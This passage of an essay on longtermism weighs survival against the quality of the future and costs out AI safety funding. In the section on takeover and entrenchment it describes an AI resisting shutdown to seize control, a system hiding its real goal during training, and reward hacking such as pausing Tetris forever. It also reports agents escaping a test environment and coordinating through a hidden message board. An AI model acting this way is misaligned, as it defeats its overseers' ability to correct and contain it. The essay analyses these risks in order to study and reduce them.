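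Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* illustrates this with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which gives an expected value of 8%. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. If Surviving were 99% and Flourishing 1%, the second gain would be 9,801 times the first.

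These ratios depend heavily on how good we think the best feasible future is. If we decide that it is twice as good as we had thought, Flourishing falls from 10% to 5% and the ratio rises from 36 to 76, although neither our prospects nor our ability to improve them has changed. A more useful result is that making surviving futures a quarter better, for example by raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5%, would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk. This holds however good the best feasible future is.

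Flourishing could be as low as 10% because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia*, a future can be wonderful by our standards and still lose most of the possible value through a single flaw. If the value of the future is the product of ten factors, and we achieve 80% on each, we get only about 11% of the possible value. The reader's essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* observes that with hundreds of factors the result could be as low as 10^-20, which would make Flourishing astronomically more important than Surviving. That seems a reason to distrust the model, which assumes that the factors multiply and that people who do well on one are no more likely to do well on the others.

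The scale can also be misleading. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, Moorhouse stressed that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one might still be far happier than the present. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their view can sound strange. It implies that we should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful.

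### Which worlds get saved?

A further argument is that worlds in need of rescue tend to be badly run. Forethought supposes that our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run:

| | Existential risk | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run | 38% | 1% |

On average, risk is 20% and Flourishing is 10%. But if we learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, because that is where most catastrophes happen. The future we saved is then worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average.

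A project's existential impact can overstate its overall impact when the futures it saves are worth much less than the others. Suppose we have an 80% chance of a future worth 100 units and a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth nothing, and a project turns half of the catastrophes into futures worth 10. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 80% to 90%, so the existential impact is 10 units. But the average value of a surviving future falls from 100 to 90, and with a 90% chance of survival, that makes the trajectory impact −9. The project's overall impact is therefore 1 unit, a tenth of its existential impact.

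The correlation could be weaker, or run the other way. If matching human abilities takes far less computing power than we expect, AI may be more dangerous, but a surviving civilisation could also do more with its resources. Forethought considers this possibility and thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, though it admits this is debatable.

### Can anyone do it?

Forethought also expects Flourishing to remain more neglected, because most people already want to avoid dying. The US government values a reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that they all die. But nobody has a comparable personal interest in how our descendants use distant galaxies. In Tremlett's symposium, some participants doubted that the $10 million figure, which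 was designed for ordinary safety rules, is of much use for thinking about extinction.

That lack of interest could also make progress harder. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space or for digital minds require governments to agree. Forethought says that if its case fails, it probably fails on tractability. MacAskill is optimistic mainly because work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics also looked hopeless a decade earlier, before researchers and new organisations found useful things to do. He is confident that work on Flourishing should have comparable priority, but not that it should have higher priority.

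Colbourn also thought that if extinction is both likely and close, work on values will not produce results in time, and argued that a global halt to the most advanced AI development was the only reasonable hope. John answered with a calculation in which the risk of extinction is 90% and the best attainable future is 1,000 times as good as the default one. Preventing extinction would raise the expected value from 0.1 to 1, while securing the best future in the worlds that survive would raise it to 100. John concluded that preventing extinction would have to be ten times as tractable to deserve priority, but these figures imply about a hundred times. The calculation also leaves out the shortage of time, which could make work on values intractable if its results would come too late.

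St Jules raised a consideration that may appeal to people who dislike gambling on tiny probabilities. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so one person's work will almost certainly make no difference to whether it does. But values can vary by degrees, and a small change to the values that get locked in might be easier to achieve and still have an enormous effect. This advantage depends on the change lasting until the lock-in. If later events are likely to erase it, the donor is still gambling on a small probability.

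When someone in the symposium asked what people would do differently if the quality of the future mattered more than survival, one participant found it surprisingly hard to think of examples. One difficulty is that more careful development of advanced AI could make both extinction and a badly run future less likely. The clearest difference was in work on asteroids and supervolcanoes, which looks less attractive on this view because it does little to change what a surviving civilisation would be like.

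## Does the rebuilt argument still single out AI?

Malaria nets save about 0.025 lives per $100. On the Earth-only estimate of 10^14 future lives, AI safety is the only one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples that beats this figure and is still open to funders. A reader who rules out space settlement and digital minds therefore has to rest much of the case for strong longtermism on the single calculation for AI safety, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it.

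### The estimate of 2021

The calculation runs as follows:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is at least 0.1%.
2. Carefully targeted spending of $1 billion would avert at least 1% of these catastrophes.
3. The $1 billion therefore lowers existential risk by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000.
4. There are ten million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by 10^-12.

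Multiplying by 10^24, 10^18 and 10^14 future lives gives the equivalent of a trillion, a million and 100 lives saved per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill based their estimate of the chance of catastrophe on two surveys, one of 352 AI researchers and one of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median answer in both was 5%. They put expert opinion at 1–10% and, to be cautious, used 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest figure. The claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes is their own judgement, and they cited no source for it.

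The next table uses the Earth-only estimate and changes the two inputs:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Share averted by $1 billion | Lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 100 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001 |

The bottom row is a pessimistic case that Greaves and MacAskill themselves consider, in which nets do 25 times as much good as AI safety work. They think it unreasonable to be this pessimistic about the risk, the spending and the size of the future all at once, but they accept that others disagree. If the future holds 10^18 lives instead, the same pessimistic assumptions about risk and spending give 10 lives per $100 for AI safety work, far more than for nets.

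The share of catastrophes that the spending averts matters most, because nobody has measured it. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, $1 billion has to avert one in 40,000 catastrophes for AI safety to do ten times as much good as nets. That share is small, but the comparison assumes that the money helps on balance. Suppose the spending either averts 1% of catastrophes or causes 1% more, and the evidence supports any probability of success between 45% and 55%. The expected result then ranges from 10 lives saved to 10 lives lost per $100, so we cannot say whether nets are better.

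### Why AI comes out so far ahead

On these figures, AI safety does about 5,500 times as much good per dollar as pandemic spending. Greaves and MacAskill use a risk of 0.1% for AI and 1 in 22,000 for pandemics, which accounts for a factor of 22. The remaining factor of 250 comes from cost, since they assume that averting 1% of AI catastrophes costs $1 billion and averting 1% of extinction-level pandemics costs $250 billion.

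Greaves and MacAskill base the AI risk on expert opinion and the pandemic risk on an average of two models. The $250 billion would pay for better healthcare systems in general, while the AI money is "carefully targeted". They note that nobody designed the healthcare programme to prevent extinction.

If we use expert estimates of pandemic risk, AI safety is no longer the only example that works. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. At 3%, the $250 billion programme saves 12 lives per $100 on the Earth-only estimate, nearly 500 times as many as nets. If $1 billion of well-targeted spending could also avert 1% of pandemics, it would save 3,000 lives per $100. AI safety would still come first, at 10,000, but only by a factor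 of about three.

### Takeover and entrenchment

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which superintelligence could ruin the future. One is a takeover, in which people build an AI system about as capable as a human, and it designs better and better versions of itself until it is superintelligent. Whatever its aims, it can achieve them more fully if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It therefore has an incentive to seize control and kill or permanently suppress humans, and it would probably succeed.

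In an entrenchment scenario, the AI system does what its owner wants. For example, an authoritarian country might develop superintelligence well before its rivals and use the lead to dominate the world. AI police would prevent rebellions, and an AI army would leave nobody to stage a coup. Before he died, the leader would hand power to an AI successor that shared his goals. He could write the goals into its code, have it learn them from his speech and behaviour, or have a computer emulate his brain.

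Dictatorships usually weaken when the ruler dies or a successor has different aims. A ruling AI would not age, could watch every part of society and could copy itself as easily as we copy software. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that its control could last as long as civilisation does.

A takeover requires that developers fail to give a system the goals they intended. Shulman and Thornley explain how this happens on a small scale. Developers score a system's outputs and adjust it to score higher, but a system can score well without doing what they wanted. One program paused Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Another learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, it still headed right. People can correct such systems now, but a much more capable one might behave well in training and hide its real goal until nobody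 could stop it.

There is more recent evidence that AI agents can get past the limits developers set. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had coordinated through a hidden message board. The incident makes the early steps of the takeover scenario easier to believe, though it falls far short of a takeover.

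Entrenchment does not require such a failure. Research that makes AI systems obey their owners would help prevent a takeover, but it would also help a dictator entrench their rule. Greaves and MacAskill therefore say that both technical safety research and policy work to get countries and companies to cooperate reduce the danger.

### Why they do not treat AI as an extinction risk

Greaves and MacAskill discuss asteroids and pandemics as extinction risks, but they discuss AI as a way of improving a future that will have a large population anyway. Whoever rules after a takeover or entrenchment will probably want to expand, they argue, because more resources help with almost any goal, whether building temples, doing research or making paperclips. Expansion takes a large workforce, so the AI example does not depend on the value of creating happy people.

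The classification also affects Thorstad's objection that persistent risk makes the future short. Suppose that without a takeover, humanity would face a 20% existential risk every century and could expect about four more good centuries. Preventing a takeover that would leave the world empty gains those four centuries. Preventing one that would lead to 10,000 centuries of misery under a stable regime also avoids that misery. The objection therefore weakens the case for preventing extinction much more than the case for preventing a terrible lock-in. But if life under the regime would be even slightly good, a total utilitarian might prefer 10,000 centuries of it to four excellent ones.

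The numerical estimate uses none of this. Greaves and MacAskill count each catastrophe as the loss of all future lives, as if it were extinction. A regime that kept half the value of the future should count half as much as extinction, and one of constant suffering should count more. They do not say how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

Maxipok also tells us to prevent takeover and entrenchment, since both would usually be existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense.

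### What experts now expect

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When an audience at Harvard answered a similar question, the median was about 50%, but those people had chosen to attend an event on the subject.

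Critics doubt that such surveys tell us much. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the question's framing. Shulman and Thornley mention that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many of the AI experts surveyed knew little about basic AI safety concepts. Katja Grace, who has led the researcher survey four times, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, but even a perfectly conducted survey would only collect opinions about something that has never happened.

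A newer survey asked about a less extreme event. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The survey ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave these figures:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
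|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Rapid" progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and "slow" progress means AI remains a capable assistant. Most catastrophes that kill 10% of people would not end civilisation, but if one in 20 were as bad as extinction, the slow-progress forecast for 2100 would be enough to reach Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%. The forecasts also leave out takeovers and dictatorships that kill few people.

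The same experts think that whether AI is the main danger depends on how fast it progresses. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10–25%. So 0.1% still looks cautious. None of the people cited estimated how much of the risk $1 billion would remove.

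### Is AI safety still neglected?

Greaves and MacAskill call neglect "crucial" to their argument. In 2021 only one major foundation, Open Philanthropy, made advanced AI a key focus, spending less than $30 million a year on it. They also describe the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind as small.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, five of which expect to give $100 million or more in 2026. Together they expect to give about $1.85 billion, although many of the figures are best guesses and some money appears twice.

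Funders therefore now spend more in a year than the $1 billion in the 2021 estimate. If each doubling of spending brings the same additional benefit, as Greaves and Tarsney assume, the roughly sixtyfold rise in spending since 2021 means that an extra dollar does about a sixtieth as much good. The Earth-only result falls from 100 lives per $100 to 1.6, which is still 65 times as good as nets. If we also raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to the 5% in the surveys, the result goes back up to about 80 lives per $100. The sixtyfold figure probably makes the fall too large, because its $30 million starting point was one funder's budget, not the whole field's.

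Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If a quarter of that went to AI safety, the same rule would reduce the published figure to about 0.25 lives per $100, only ten times the figure for nets. A post from The Counterfactual argues that funders cannot solve the problem just by expanding existing fellowships and research groups. If they tried, returns might fall faster than the rule implies.

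Money may also be the wrong thing to measure. Coefficient Giving says that it is held back mainly by a shortage of staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new organisations, it describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns". Coefficient Giving is recruiting, so it has a reason to stress such gaps, but if it is right, AI safety now needs people more than money. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of Adam, a graduate who can become either a development economist or an AI safety researcher. Their argument may now apply better to him than to a philanthropist with $10,000.

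The AI companies do more about safety than they did in 2021. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research and two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigate on site for six days. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model. But Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, and The Next Web points out that much of the next wave of philanthropic money will come from shares in the companies under scrutiny. If those shares fell, less money would be available to scrutinize them.

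Companies also compete with one another, and donations do little to change that. Shulman and Thornley warn that rivals may cut corners to be first. The company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release a dangerous system, so one careless company could undo the others' caution.

### Three views of why AI matters

People who agree that AI deserves attention can still disagree about why. Some longtermists think that preventing takeover should come first. Others think AI matters mainly because it could make many different features of society permanent. Shulman and Thornley argue that the danger to people alive today is reason enough for governments to act. The table shows which premises each view needs:

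| Premise | Prevent takeover first | Shape what AI makes permanent | Protect people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-future welfare matters as much as ours | Yes | Yes | No |
| The benefits last for a very long time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surviving futures differ greatly in value, and we can influence which one we get | No | Yes | No |
| We can reduce the risk of AI catastrophe at a reasonable cost | Yes | No | Yes |
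| The catastrophe could come within a few decades | No | No | Yes |

**Preventing takeover.** Expected-value estimates favour a focus on preventing AI takeover if AI catastrophe is fairly likely and other ways of improving the future are less promising. Defenders of this view must explain why control by an AI would last but smaller differences in values and institutions would not matter much. Their best reply builds on Beckstead's 2013 concession that people with the right values would probably repair most other mistakes later. This is plausible for a bad tax system, but less plausible for a constitution that an AI enforces and nobody can amend.

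**Shaping what AI makes permanent.** In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi treat the arrival of AGI as a key moment of lock-in, partly because people may hand control to AI systems, willingly or not. Decisions about digital minds and space, which they call grand challenges, might follow soon afterwards. They suggest delaying AGI, perhaps through international limits on computing power, to give people longer to think. They also suggest spreading power among countries and companies, and using AI to help people reason about ethics.

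This view extends the 2021 entrenchment scenario from dictatorship to less dramatic flaws. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of locking in the world's institutions this century. If spending $1 billion improved the locked-in future by an average of 0.01% of the value of a good future, the expected gain would be 0.001% of that value. Greaves and MacAskill expect the same gain from preventing catastrophe. But nobody has shown that $1 billion can achieve this either.

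A Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts gives some support to the worry about power. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the survey's eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. But authoritarian governments have often fallen, and the forecast does not cover whether AI would make these ones permanent.

The two longtermist views can recommend different policies. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 units and a takeover leaves 0, and that the chance of a takeover is now 10% and the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 2%. Suppose also that putting all advanced AI under one government project would end the race between companies and lower the chance of a takeover to 8%, but raise the chance of a dictatorship to 5%. Someone who considered only takeover would approve of the project. But the chance of a good future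 would fall from 88% to 87%, so the project would be worthwhile only if the dictatorship kept more than a third of the value of a good future.

**Protecting people now alive.** Shulman and Thornley think governments should do much more about AI, pandemics and nuclear war even if future generations do not matter at all. They use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a 17% chance over the next century that at least one such disaster kills at least five billion people. If the danger is the same in every decade, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

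They then apply the test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution:

1. A set of precautions costing less than $400 billion would lower the risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. This would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
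4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is worth $646 billion today.
5. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The precautions therefore pass the test without relying on longtermism. Shulman and Thornley think they would reduce the risk by nearer 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. But the size of the reduction is again a judgement. They support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

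They do not make a separate calculation for AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, but we can make one from the 2021 estimate. If $1 billion lowers everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, it saves 3,300 Americans in expectation, whose lives are worth $23 billion at the same value per life. If the catastrophe would have happened in ten years, the discounted benefit is about $12 billion. If it would have happened in 50 years, the benefit is less than $0.8 billion, and the spending fails the test. The case for protecting people now alive therefore depends on dangerous AI arriving fairly soon, which a longtermist does not need to assume.

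It is also a better argument for governments than for donors. The US government will pay millions of dollars to save one American, but a donor can save a child with bed nets for about $4,000. If we count only people alive today, nets save about three times as many lives per dollar as AI safety does on the 2021 estimate. AI safety does better if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.3%. At 5%, spending $1 billion on it saves 4 million lives, compared with 250,000 for nets. But if an extra dollar now does only a sixtieth as much good as in 2021, the 4 million falls to about 65,000. A donor who wants to put AI safety first at today's level of spending may still need to count future generations.

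Shulman and Thornley also leave longtermism out because it would require too much of governments. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept enormous costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or train people to live permanently underground so they could rebuild civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Voters would reject such a government, so Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. They argue that this would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strong longtermist policy.

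That claim is more convincing for disasters that kill people than for lock-in. The calculation counts deaths, so it would give no weight to preventing a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody, or to the treatment of digital minds. Shulman and Thornley do allow for some spending purely for the sake of the far future, such as on refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. They think longtermists should try to persuade the public to value such projects, and that governments should then fund them up to what people are willing to pay.
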